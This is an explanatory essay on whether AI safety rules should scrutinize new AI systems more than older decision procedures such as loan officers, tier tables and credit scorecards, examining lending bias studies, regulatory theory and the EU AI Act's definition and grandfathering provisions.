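# Should AI safety rules scrutinize new systems more than the older decision procedures they replace?

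## Old and new decision procedures, and two ways of regulating them

Banks, welfare offices and insurers decide large numbers of similar cases using decision procedures, which are settled ways of reaching decisions. A decision procedure may be a person's judgement, a written rule, a points table, a statistical model or an AI system. Many AI laws apply only to systems that meet a legal definition of AI, so they often exclude older methods, even those used to make the same decisions about the same people. A lender may therefore have to test and document a new AI system under a law that imposes no requirements on the legacy procedure it replaces. Lawmakers in other fields, including chemicals and electricity, have treated old and new differently for decades, and much of the debate about whether they should comes from those fields.

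### One loan application, five ways to decide it

The oldest way to handle a personal loan application is for an official to read it and decide. Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, studied a high-cost British lender whose examiners decided on the spot, with standard credit information and little contact with the applicant. The lender assigned first-time applicants to examiners in blind rotation, so strict and lenient examiners saw similar people, and the researchers could estimate how profitable borderline applicants were. Borderline immigrant applicants brought in £570 more long-run profit than borderline native-born ones, nearly four times as much. Judged by the lender's own profits, its examiners were rejecting immigrants they should have accepted, and they showed a similar bias against older applicants. Prejudice does not seem to have been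 the cause, because the bias disappeared when measured by short-term default, which the lender used to evaluate its examiners. Who reviews the application can also matter. A post on the World Bank's finance blog reports that minority mortgage applicants were 1.6% less likely to be rejected by a minority loan officer than by a white one.

A written rule takes away some of that discretion. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Shams and Nguyen describe a lender whose guidelines told underwriters how to value facts such as credit score and income, and so how to sort borrowers into risk tiers. Everyone in a tier got the same interest rate. A rule-based system is software that applies instructions of this kind, all written by people and none learned from data. Its weakness is coarseness, since borrowers who are nearly alike get different rates if a tier boundary separates them, while those at opposite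 ends of a tier get the same rate.

A scorecard gives points for facts about the applicant and adds them up. The points usually come from a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of facts into a probability. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts, the probability of default is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

where the weights b are the ones that best fit the lender's past loans. Rescale and round them, and they become points that a clerk could add on paper. The machine that Jansen and colleagues set against human underwriters was a close relative, an equation whose weights came from a regression. Such a formula inherits whatever was peculiar about the past loans, goes stale when the economy changes, and in its plain form misses cases where two facts matter only in combination.

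A machine-learned model is also fitted to past data, but it can pick up combinations and thresholds that nobody specified, sometimes among thousands of variables. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans from 2019 on a US online platform where no human took part in approval or pricing. They compared returns across groups, which should be about equal if the lender prices risk correctly. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They traced the gaps to a model that overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, though it used neither race nor gender. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the lender withheld its internal risk score and the researchers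 had to train a substitute model on the same variables.

The newest procedure is a language-model agent, a program that reads the documents, works through them in words and can call other software before it answers. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether such agents discriminate, instructs the agent to approve or refuse a loan and to choose an interest tier from 1 to 5. In one variant, the agent may first use a tool to request one more piece of information, such as a reference check. Banks already use agents for parts of the job. First Internet Bank of Indiana uses them to review small-business loan applications for compliance, which cut eight to ten hours of work to under one, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

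Agents fail in some familiar ways and some unfamiliar ones. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contains 188 test cases built from questions that real users had asked a loan assistant. The best of seven models scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed items and wrongly included ones. Its errors clustered by case. After failing one version of a case, it was 10.7 times as likely to fail a second version as it was after passing the first. When the researchers asked which deposits might come from abroad, the seven models together flagged 74.0% of transfers under non-English names and 15.7% of those under English names.

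These studies can't be used to rank the five procedures, because they cover different lenders and measure different things. Dobbie and colleagues compared two procedures on the same applicants, and estimated that the lender would have earned over 21% more per applicant with a machine-learned rule aimed at long-run profit than with its examiners. But a high-cost lender's profit is a poor measure of how well its borrowers fare, and the rule existed only in the researchers' calculations. Lenders also combine procedures. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when they had gathered "soft" information, and less when they were tired or averse to algorithms.

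### What scrutiny consists of

Scrutiny here means whatever a rule requires to show that a system is acceptable: testing, documentation, approval, monitoring, audit, or an explanation to the person affected. One example is the guidance for American banks that three federal regulators issued jointly in April 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, summarises it in *Model Risk Management* (2026). Under the guidance, a bank should test a model during development, validate its conceptual soundness and its results, monitor it in use, and decide who is responsible for it. The guidance is advisory, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring it.

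It covers quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, including a scorecard derived from a regression. It excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, so a tier table written by hand is probably exempt. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing fast. The oldest and newest software are therefore both outside its scope, though the regulators plan a request for information on banks' use of AI. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) reports that banks already use AI to rate business borrowers and draft loan memos, and that in many cases their internal policies have not caught up.

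The choice of test also matters. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulated a credit decision by several language-model agents with different roles. It found that hints of a prestigious education changed applicants' scores but barely affected approvals, so an auditor who counted only approvals would have missed the change in scores.

A rule can vary three things independently. The first is the level of safety, such as how many wrong refusals to tolerate or how large an error to allow for any one group of applicants. The second is whether the lender or the regulator must prove that a procedure meets that level. The third is whether that proof is due before the first decision or only after complaints arrive. Suppose a regulator allows an old scorecard and a new agent the same error rate, but requires proof from the agent's owner before launch and looks into the scorecard only if somebody complains.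 If the error rate is hard to measure, the scorecard stays in use while the agent is kept out because its owner can't prove that it meets the same standard.

### Screening and standard setting

Peter Huber, an engineer and lawyer, built a general account of regulation on this difference in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (1983). He distinguished two regimes, screening and standard setting. Under screening, anyone who wants to introduce a product or activity must first ask permission and prove that it is acceptably safe. Under standard setting, people carry on as before until the regulator shows that something is harmful enough to restrict. Huber observed that Congress generally screens new risks and sets standards for old ones. For example, it required nuclear power plants to obtain a licence, but set standards for the hazards of burning coal. It also told the Environmental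 Protection Agency (EPA) to screen major new chemicals, but only to set standards for chemicals already in significant use before 1973.

Often nobody knows enough about a thing to show that it is either safe or dangerous. Screening excludes such things, while standard setting allows them. Huber illustrated this with a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, had tried to make employers prove that exposure to chemicals known to cause cancer in animals was safe. The Court held that OSHA had to show a significant risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, can refuse a new food additive because it does not know whether the additive is safe.

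Whoever bears the burden of proof pays for the tests. Huber pointed out that if a pesticide's tests cost $20 million and its maker expects to earn $19 million from it, the maker will never submit it, however safe it is. Delay hurts the applicant under screening, but under standard setting it saves a firm the cost of complying. The required level of safety tends to differ too, because statutes for old risks usually limit what compliance may cost. In a 1981 case, the Court upheld a cotton-dust standard that OSHA estimated would leave 15% of textile workers with byssinosis, a lung disease, because anything stricter would have cost the industry too much. In the laws Huber surveyed, all three dimensions of scrutiny therefore disfavored new risks, although a legislature could have set each one separately.

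Huber argued that Congress does this because legislators notice what is lost by removing old risks but overlook what is lost by excluding new ones. Removing an old risk means visible spending, angry firms and consumers who lose products they are used to. The only loss from excluding a new risk is the benefit it would have brought, and the people who would have enjoyed that benefit seldom know what they have missed. Huber thought the resulting belief, that society loses less by excluding a unit of new risk than by removing a unit of old risk, was plainly wrong. He gave the example of patients who wait years for a drug that other countries have already approved.

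Huber considered three rival explanations. The first is that we screen new hazards because we know less about them, but he replied that information is poor even for hazards as old as asbestos and wood fires. The second is that people react differently to rare catastrophes and everyday killers, but he replied that old technologies cause rare catastrophes too. He was more sympathetic to the third, from the economist Robert Crandall, who attributed the division between old and new to politics, with the old industrial states of the Frost Belt protecting themselves against the newer Sun Belt. Huber granted that all three play some part, but his dismissals are quick. We may know too little about asbestos and still know more about it than about a chemical invented last year. Crandall's explanation is also largely compatible with Huber's, since both depend on old industries having defenders that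 new ones lack.

The essay rests on a point about substitution, a shift from a more heavily regulated option to a less regulated one that does the same job. Huber argued that most new products replace something rather than simply adding to total risk, yet agencies often could not lawfully compare a new product with what it would replace. The FDA took ten years to approve the sweetener aspartame, and could not have approved it merely for being safer than saccharin, which was already on sale. Huber wanted regulators to judge substitutes together, by more or less uniform criteria. *Redistributing Risk* (Whipple, 1985) took up the argument with another pair of sweeteners. The United States had banned cyclamate and kept saccharin, Canada had done the reverse, and high-dose animal tests seemed to show more danger from saccharin. Whipple generalized from the examples more cautiously than Huber did.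 He wrote that nobody knew how common such cases were, and that many safety measures, if not most, worked without conspicuously shifting risk.

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in 2016, which complicates Huber's contrast in two ways. EPA's *The Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act* (2016) explains that, under the new version, the agency must make an affirmative finding on a new chemical before it can reach the market. That requirement was new, so screening in Huber's day was looser than he suggests. The law also requires the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals for unreasonable risk, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016), so older chemicals are less protected from scrutiny than before.

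The other complication is that new technologies do not always need approval before they are used. Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, asked why federal agencies had not regulated fracking, e-cigarettes or self-driving cars. An American agency that wants to make a rule must answer public comments, weigh costs against benefits and defend its reasoning in court, and it lacks the facts to do so when a technology is new. It waits, and meanwhile the industry grows strong enough to resist regulation. One of these agencies was the FDA, Huber's model of a gatekeeper. Wansley bases the claim on cases and concedes that there is no general proof and that the evidence for self-driving cars is only suggestive. Still, the cases show that new technologies get the stricter treatment Huber described only if a legislature has required prior approval in time. Otherwise, they get the lenient treatment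 that Huber thought was reserved for old ones.

### The question for AI

AI rules can exempt older procedures in two ways. An exemption by method excludes a system because of the technique it uses. For example, the American bank guidance probably doesn't cover a hand-written tier table. An exemption by date, or grandfathering, excludes a system because it was in use before the rule applied, which is how chemicals from before 1973 escaped screening. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law of its kind, contains both.

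Those who favour stricter scrutiny of new AI systems than of the procedures they replace argue that people have had years to learn how the old procedure fails but have no such experience with the new system. They add that one flawed system can repeat its mistake across many cases, and that a regulator who waits for proof of harm may find the system too entrenched to remove. Opponents argue that a wrongful refusal does an applicant the same harm whether an official, a points table or an AI agent produced it. They think scrutiny should depend on how much harm a procedure can do, and that checking only the new procedure gives organisations a reason to keep the old one even when it is worse.

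## How laws separate AI from older methods

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, imposes duties on "AI systems" and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The duties on AI systems do not apply to a system outside the Act's definition, whatever it decides. Most systems inside the definition are also exempt from them, because the heavy requirements cover only uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy or eligible for public benefits. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), these requirements start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. A lender's scorecard plainly has a listed use, so whether the Act regulates it depends almost entirely on whether it is an AI system.

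### The definition, element by element

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) lists seven elements in the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. An AI system (1) runs on a machine, (2) has some degree of autonomy, (3) may adapt after deployment, (4) has explicit or implicit objectives, and (5) infers from its input how to generate (6) outputs, meaning predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that (7) can influence a physical or virtual environment. A lender's hand-written tier table, typed into a program that looks up an applicant's interest rate, can show how much each element excludes.

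The program runs on a machine, so it meets the first element, which excludes only procedures carried out by people or on paper. Autonomy is nearly as easy to satisfy. The Commission's test is whether a system can produce an output by itself once somebody has entered the inputs, and the program can. Adaptiveness excludes nothing, because under the definition a system "may" be adaptive but doesn't have to be. The program's objective is to price loans by risk, and its output is a decision that changes what the borrower pays. Six of the seven elements therefore seem to fit a lookup table that a programmer could have written fifty years ago.

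The autonomy requirement is less clear than it sounds. The Commission adds that no human may have "explicitly and exactly specified" the output, and a strict reader could object that whoever wrote the table did just that. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) observed in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that autonomy means nearly the same as inference on the strict reading, and doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary software on the loose one. On either reading, whether a system counts as AI depends on the word "infers".

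The Act explains what it means by inference in Recital 12, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasoning that precede its articles. The term covers both obtaining outputs and deriving "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data". Almost any program obtains outputs from inputs, but the Commission emphasizes deriving models, which happens mainly while people are building the system. The recital names machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" as the two families of techniques that make inference possible. It excludes systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The tier table is outside the Act because people wrote its rules, regardless of whether its tiers are reasonable.

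In *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024) applied the distinction to software that decides asylum claims. The software is an AI system if it learned its method from data, but not if it applies human-written rules, however complex or consequential those rules are. They also imagined a logic-based program that first works out a method for deciding claims and then applies it. That would count as AI, but they doubted that such a program can exist, and the logicians they informally consulted did not support the idea. They note that the legal scholar Krönke objects and wants the Act to cover complex rule-based systems because these can also be opaque.

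If Hermanns and colleagues are right, the logic-based family is almost empty, and it is hard to explain why the recital names it. The Commission gives several examples of the family, including early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which drew conclusions from knowledge that doctors had supplied. Yet later in the same document it refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how to tell the two apart. It also counts search methods as an AI technique but excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in these examples and argues that the Commission magnified a contradiction about human-written rules that was already in the recital.

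### How the list of techniques disappeared

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, used a simpler test, defining AI as software developed with any technique on an attached list. The list had three entries: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and a group containing statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation. Logistic regression is a statistical approach, so the definition covered a scorecard built with it.

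Glauner (2022), in *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission*, objected that the proposal's mixed group of methods covered almost all software. A program that computes the mean of some numbers uses a statistical procedure, so it would count as AI under the proposal. Glauner, who teaches AI at a German institute of technology and had given this evidence to French and German parliamentary committees, concluded that any company using software would face unforeseeable risks.

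The example is fair, but the conclusion is too strong, because the documentation, registration and incident-reporting duties that Glauner complained about applied only to high-risk applications. A program that averaged a shop's daily sales would have counted as AI but been exempt from those duties. Still, a definition that covers nearly everything excludes almost nothing, so the proposal would have depended wholly on its list of uses to determine which systems the duties covered.

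In late 2022, the Council of the EU (2022), in which the member governments negotiate, narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in order to separate AI more clearly from "more classical software systems". The change dropped other statistical methods, but according to Poretschkin and Naeven it kept regression, since the Council moved its description of the techniques into two recitals and listed logistic regression there as machine learning.

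The final Act has no list. Its definition closely follows one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and depends on the capability to infer. Neither Article 3(1) nor Recital 12 mentions regression. The drafting history therefore gives a little support both to people who think the Act covers scorecards, because lawmakers had called regression machine learning and never took it back, and to people who think it doesn't, because lawmakers deleted the sentence.

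### The Commission's four exclusions

The Act told the Commission to publish guidelines on the definition. They bind nobody, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In them, the Commission describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition although some of them can infer "in a narrow manner":

- Systems for improving mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that speeds up part of a weather simulation or helps a satellite to share out its bandwidth.
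- Basic data processing, such as databases, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The chess program is here.
- Simple prediction systems, such as one that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

Hardly anyone would want a safety law to cover these examples, but the Commission's reasons for excluding them are less convincing. It says they have a limited ability to analyse patterns and adjust their output autonomously, although it has already explained that a system need not adapt at all to count as AI. It then says that simple predictors may "technically" be machine learning but fall outside the definition because a basic statistical rule could match their performance. Taken literally, this tests what a system achieves rather than how it was built, so it would exempt an elaborate neural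 network that predicted no better than an average. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls the appeal to performance an excuse.

### Paragraph 42 and logistic regression

The Commission discusses regression under the heading of mathematical optimisation. In paragraph 42, it excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that accelerate or approximate well-established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". That last phrase could mean that regression models are themselves excluded, or that they are examples of the older methods that an excluded system speeds up. If they are only examples, a tool that makes a regression run faster is outside the Act, but the paragraph does not exempt a scorecard.

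Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported on the day the Commission published its guidelines that they excluded regression from the definition, as the banks had asked. The sentence after the one that mentions regression supports that reading, because it refers to "those models" and regression is the nearest thing to a model in the sentence before. Little else in the passage supports it. The examples that follow are about weather and satellites, and none involves decisions about people. Poretschkin and Naeven add that fitting a regression is an optimisation, since software looks for the weights that make the error smallest, but so is fitting any other machine-learned model. Fitting either kind of model generally has nothing to do with improving or accelerating an optimisation method.

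The stated reason is harder to defend than the wording. The Commission says regression models have the capacity to infer but "do not transcend 'basic data processing'". According to Recital 12, an AI system's capacity to infer transcends basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". If that sentence describes what inference is, then anything that can infer goes beyond basic data processing. A defender could reply that the recital describes only an AI system's capacity to infer, and that other systems may have a weaker capacity that doesn't transcend basic data processing. But four paragraphs later the Commission defines basic data processing as following fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Estimating a scorecard's weights from past loans is modelling in any ordinary sense of the word, so it doesn't fit that definition.

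The Commission then gives one sign of basic data processing, that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". Under paragraph 42, a technique may therefore stop counting as AI once it has been around for long enough, whereas no one suggested that the older chemicals in Huber's essay were any less chemicals for their age. A footnote to the quoted sentence mentions the Act's separate exemption by date.

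Age is a poor test for separating AI from older methods. The works that Poretschkin and Naeven cite for standard machine-learning methods include one from 1967 on nearest neighbours, which classifies a new case by looking up the most similar past ones, and one from 1984 on growing decision trees. If years of use counted for much, these methods would soon fall outside the Act too. However, the Commission says only that long use "could be" an indication. Long use may also affect how much checking a system needs, but that concerns risk, which the Act addresses in its list of uses.

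The ICCL responded to the guidelines a day after they appeared, arguing that the Act covers logistic regression. It read paragraph 42 as applying only to optimisation, and cited paragraph 45, where the Commission distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computing performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. The ICCL argued that using regression to decide who receives public assistance would involve the second kind. It also read the recital's "learning, reasoning or modelling" as alternatives, any one of which is enough, and thought that how long a method has been used should be irrelevant.

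The argument from the recital is the better one. Paragraph 45 concerns systems that adjust themselves, and a scorecard with fixed weights doesn't adjust itself once it is in use. The ICCL doesn't need that point, though, because non-binding guidelines can't exclude from the Act something that the Act's definition covers. But the ICCL can't show that a court would read the definition as the ICCL does.

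The Commission does not appear to have revised the passage since the ICCL criticized it. The European Commission (2025) published a first version of the guidelines on 6 February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July with the criticized sentences unchanged. recht.nl's *EU guidelines on the definition of AI* reports that updates would follow as practical experience and new cases came in. In March 2026, the European Central Bank (2026), which supervises banks in the euro area, still cited paragraph 42 of the July text as needing clarification.

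Lawmakers could have settled whether the AI Act covers linear and logistic regression in the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law to simplify the Act. The Luxembourg bankers' association, ABBL, complained that the proposal left the definition of an AI system unchanged, and asked for an express exclusion of both methods. The opening recitals of the final text justify a new definition of "safety component" and new categories of company size, but Recital 12 of the AI Act still reads as it did in 2024. Lenders therefore know when the high-risk duties will start, but not whether those duties will apply to their most common kind of scorecard. The American bank guidance, by contrast, does cover such scorecards.

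### Two scorecards from the same records

Poretschkin and Naeven tried to replace the yes-or-no question with a scale. They asked how much of a system's rule the data had determined, and how much people had fixed beforehand.

| Level | What the data determine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A hand-written tier table |
| 1 | The numbers in a formula whose form people chose | Plain logistic regression |
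| 2 | Which of several ready-made options to use | Regression in which software picks the variables |
| 3 | The structure of the rule itself | Decision trees (3a), where one can read the rule; nearest neighbours (3b), where one can't |
| 4 | The features from which the system works | Deep neural networks, including language models |

At Level 1, for instance, people might decide that the answer has the form ax² + bx + c and use data to find a, b and c. More data can't change that form. At Level 3, nobody has chosen the form in advance. Poretschkin and Naeven are confident that Level 0 is outside the Act and that Levels 3 and 4 are inside. If paragraph 42 exempts regression, Level 1 is outside too and Level 2 is doubtful. But fitting weights to data could also count as deriving a model from data, which would put Level 1 inside.

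They then built two credit scorecards from one public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. It records ten facts about each person and whether they defaulted, defined as falling more than 90 days behind on a payment. They dropped age and number of dependants on ethical grounds, used 70% of the records to build the cards and kept the rest for testing. Both cards get their points from a logistic regression. They differ mainly in binning, a step before the regression.

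Binning cuts a numerical fact into intervals, so that everyone with a monthly income between, say, 5,000 and 7,000 gets the same points. Each bin first receives a "weight of evidence":

WoE = ln (share of all repayers who are in the bin / share of all defaulters who are in the bin)

In one trial binning, people with incomes of 9,900 or more made up 13.7% of the repayers and 8.7% of the defaulters. That bin's weight of evidence is ln(13.7/8.7), or about 0.45, and a positive number means the bin is safer than average. The regression uses these weights instead of raw incomes.

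For the automated card, a decision-tree algorithm chose where to cut. It measures how mixed a bin is by its entropy,

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

where p is the share of defaulters. Entropy is zero if everyone in the bin repaid or everyone defaulted, and highest at half and half. The algorithm finds the cut that reduces entropy most, then cuts the resulting pieces in the same way until it reaches limits that the researchers had set. Each bin had to hold at least 5% of the borrowers, for example, and risk had to move in one direction as income rose. Software also picked the variables, adding whichever one improved the model most until the gains became negligible.

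To build the manual card, the researchers looked at tables of default rates, chose the cutoffs themselves, mostly at round numbers, and kept the variables that passed a threshold for predictive value.

They compared the cards on AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The automated card scored 0.8517 and the manual card 0.8502, so the automated card would correctly order about 15 more of every 10,000 such pairs. AUROC can make a model look better than it is when defaults are rare, as they are here at around 7%. On average precision, which is more sensitive to performance on the rare cases, the gap was wider, at 0.3737 against 0.3602, though still small.

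The two scorecards share five variables and differ in the sixth. The table shows an invented applicant's scores on both, using the points that Poretschkin and Naeven published. Each additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment.

| Fact about the applicant | Automated card | Manual card |
|---|---|---|
| Once 30–59 days late in the past two years | −13 | −14 |
| Never 60–89 days late | 3 | 3 |
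| Never 90 days late | 6 | 6 |
| Uses 25% of available credit | 13 | 16 |
| Monthly income of 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Debts and living costs take 20% of income | 4 | not used |
| One property loan | not used | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 14 |

One point is a very small difference, yet the two cards may have different legal positions. Poretschkin and Naeven assign a whole system the level of its highest component. The automated card is therefore at Level 3a, because a tree constructed its bins, and it is an AI system on either reading of paragraph 42. The manual card is at Level 1, so if the paragraph exempts regression, a lender using that card has no duties under the Act. An inspector who looked only at the final model would see a logistic regression in both cases and miss the difference.

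Two cards with nearly identical accuracy can still treat the same applicant differently. If the invented applicant used 55% of the available credit instead of 25%, the automated card would subtract 12 points and the manual card would subtract none, because its hand-drawn bin runs from 30% to 60%. The applicant would total −12 on the automated card and −2 on the manual card, where the estimated odds of repayment would be about 1.4 times as high. The manual card, which the Act may not cover, thus has the same coarseness as hand-written tiers.

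The legal answer depends on how much a lender's analysts change the machine's bins. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, the card stays at Level 3a if analysts merge two similar bins, but replacing the machine's cuts with their own "destroys the capability to infer". In Poretschkin and Naeven's automated card, software would still choose the variables after that change, leaving the card at Level 2, where the legal answer is doubtful.

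The scale is a proposal with no legal force, and its treatment of the manual card is open to question. The researchers chose their cuts after studying how many people had defaulted in each income group, which is roughly what the algorithm did. For the three variables that count late payments, both methods produced exactly the same bins. Poretschkin and Naeven still class the manual bins as Level 0, the same level as a rule written without looking at any data. The level depends on who made the cuts rather than how good they are, and nobody could work out the level from the finished card.

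### The case for a line drawn by method

Defining AI by method still has advantages. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act lists legal certainty as one aim of defining AI clearly. A firm needs to know whether a law applies before it builds a product, and at that point it knows which technique it is using. It may not know how much harm the product will do until people have used it for years. A definition based on method also lets most software developers tell from Article 3 that the Act does not apply to them.

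This defence would be stronger if the definition had provided certainty. In *EU Commission publishes Guidelines on definition of an "AI system"*, the law firm Matheson regrets that businesses did not get the certainty they had hoped for. The Commission rules out an exhaustive list and wants each system assessed on its own characteristics. That approach is flexible, but a small lender can't look up whether its system counts as AI. The problem may be where the Commission drew the line more than the idea of drawing one by method. Stating expressly whether regression counts as AI would remove most of the doubt about scorecards.

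The European Central Bank wants the Act to exclude linear and logistic regression from the high-risk category when lenders use them alone for credit scoring, and not only for the sake of certainty. These models have a small, stable set of parameters, and statisticians have well-established tools for interpreting them. In the bank's view, the Act's stricter requirements are mainly for complex or self-learning systems whose workings nobody can see. On this account, method is a reasonable proxy for risk. The bank would still want a regression assessed as part of any more complex system it belongs to, which might well bring the automated card back into the high-risk category.

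Transparency makes a model easier to check, but somebody still has to check it. A lender can read every weight in a scorecard without checking whether it treats one group of applicants worse than another. If regression is so easy to explain, showing that it works properly should also take little work, which is an argument for light requirements more than for none. The European Central Bank adds that bank supervisors already scrutinise these models heavily. In the same opinion, however, it notes that its mandate is the safety and soundness of banks. A model can serve that mandate and still be bad for some applicants. The ECB also says that supervisors like itself generally will not or cannot pursue breaches of the AI Act.

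The defence of the method test is strongest for spreadsheets and hand-written rules. The list of high-risk uses would already exclude nearly every spreadsheet, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The method test therefore matters mainly for the few spreadsheets and tables used to decide on loans or benefits, and a critic will say that those are the ones worth checking. But some lawmakers prefer to define AI by function, and under that definition a lender that uses only a spreadsheet formula to refuse anyone with an income below a fixed sum could need the same technical file for it as for a neural network. The formula's author can state the entire rule in one sentence, and an applicant or a court can dispute it without an expert, so requirements designed for systems that learn would add paperwork but very little information.

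## Exemptions for systems already in use or similar to old ones

A hiring tool or credit scorecard that plainly counts as AI can still be exempt from the EU's AI Act because of its age. Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties began, and for most private users the exemption never expires. American medical-device law has a similar exemption for old devices, and it gives new devices an easier route to market if they resemble old ones.

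### Article 111 and the moving cut-off

The Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, rewrote Article 111(2) of the AI Act in July 2026. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the Act's duties for such systems begin, the Act now applies to its makers and users only if its design undergoes "significant changes" from that date on. The Act's bans apply to systems of any age.

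The rules for high-risk AI apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. These include CV-sorting software, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as an example of high-risk AI. For AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. Article 111(2) mentions only a single "date of application", but the natural reading is that each category has its own.

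Systems intended for public authorities get a grace period instead of a permanent exemption. Their providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system doesn't change. *Recital 177*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, cites public accountability as the reason for this difference. It also gives the end of 2030 as the deadline for AI components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems.

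The Omnibus postponed the start of the duties and moved the cut-off for the exemption along with it:

| Date | Under the original Act | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Duties start for stand-alone systems; exemption closes for all high-risk systems | Exemption stays open |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties start for AI in regulated products | Exemption stays open |
| 2 December 2027 | | Duties start and exemption closes for stand-alone systems |
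| 2 August 2028 | | Duties start and exemption closes for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for systems intended for public authorities | The same |

Stand-alone systems gained sixteen more months to qualify. AI in regulated products gained twenty-four, although its duties start only twelve months later than planned, because its old cut-off came a year before those duties. If vendors launch ten new types of stand-alone high-risk system a month, the delay exempts 160 more types. If a fifth of them disappear or change significantly each year, about 82 are still exempt three years later. These invented numbers illustrate that the effect of the delay depends heavily on how often vendors redesign their products. The exemption will probably last longest for older techniques such as scorecards, which can stay the same for years, while a language-model agent may change every few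 months.

The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, supports this explanation. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The EDPB, the board of Europe's data protection authorities, was concerned nonetheless and joined the EU's data protection supervisor in asking lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties. Parliament approved the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the Omnibus for only delaying the high-risk duties, which Raposo considers excessive.

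Late standards are a good reason to delay the duties, but not to permanently exempt a system first sold in 2027. Lawmakers could have postponed the duties and then applied them to everyone. They did almost the same elsewhere in the Omnibus with the rule that providers must mark AI-generated text, images and sound as artificial. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 got four extra months to comply.

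### Two identical hiring systems

Suppose two rival vendors license the same hiring software from one developer and sell it under their own names. One makes its first sale, to a retailer, on 2 November 2027, and the other makes its first sale on 2 January 2028. The two systems rank the same applicants in the same order and make the same mistakes.

Before selling its system, the second vendor must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight and accuracy, and complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets them. The first vendor does not have to do any of this, and its customer has none of the Act's duties for users. Data protection law still applies to both systems, but the AI Act protects a wrongly rejected applicant only against the second vendor's system.

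The first vendor also keeps its advantage for copies it sells after November. Recital 39 of the Omnibus extends the exemption to every unit of the same "type and model", as long as one unit was lawfully on the market in time and the design has not changed. A retailer could therefore buy a copy in 2035 and still have no obligations under the high-risk rules.

If the first customer had been a town council, the August 2030 deadline might apply. The deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities", and the Act defines intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A vendor that advertises only to private employers could argue that a council's purchase doesn't make its product subject to it.

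The second vendor might reply that its system is the same type and model as the first, since the code is identical, but Recital 39 doesn't define that phrase. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argued that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems existing at the same time are the same. In one example, a vendor offers airports two face-recognition systems that use the same models and are equally accurate, but one is faster. The buyers say the two are the same and want the lower price, while the vendor says they are different. Ferrario proposed treating two systems as identical if they have the same function, make the same commitments on matters such as accuracy and fairness, and fulfil them to the same degree.

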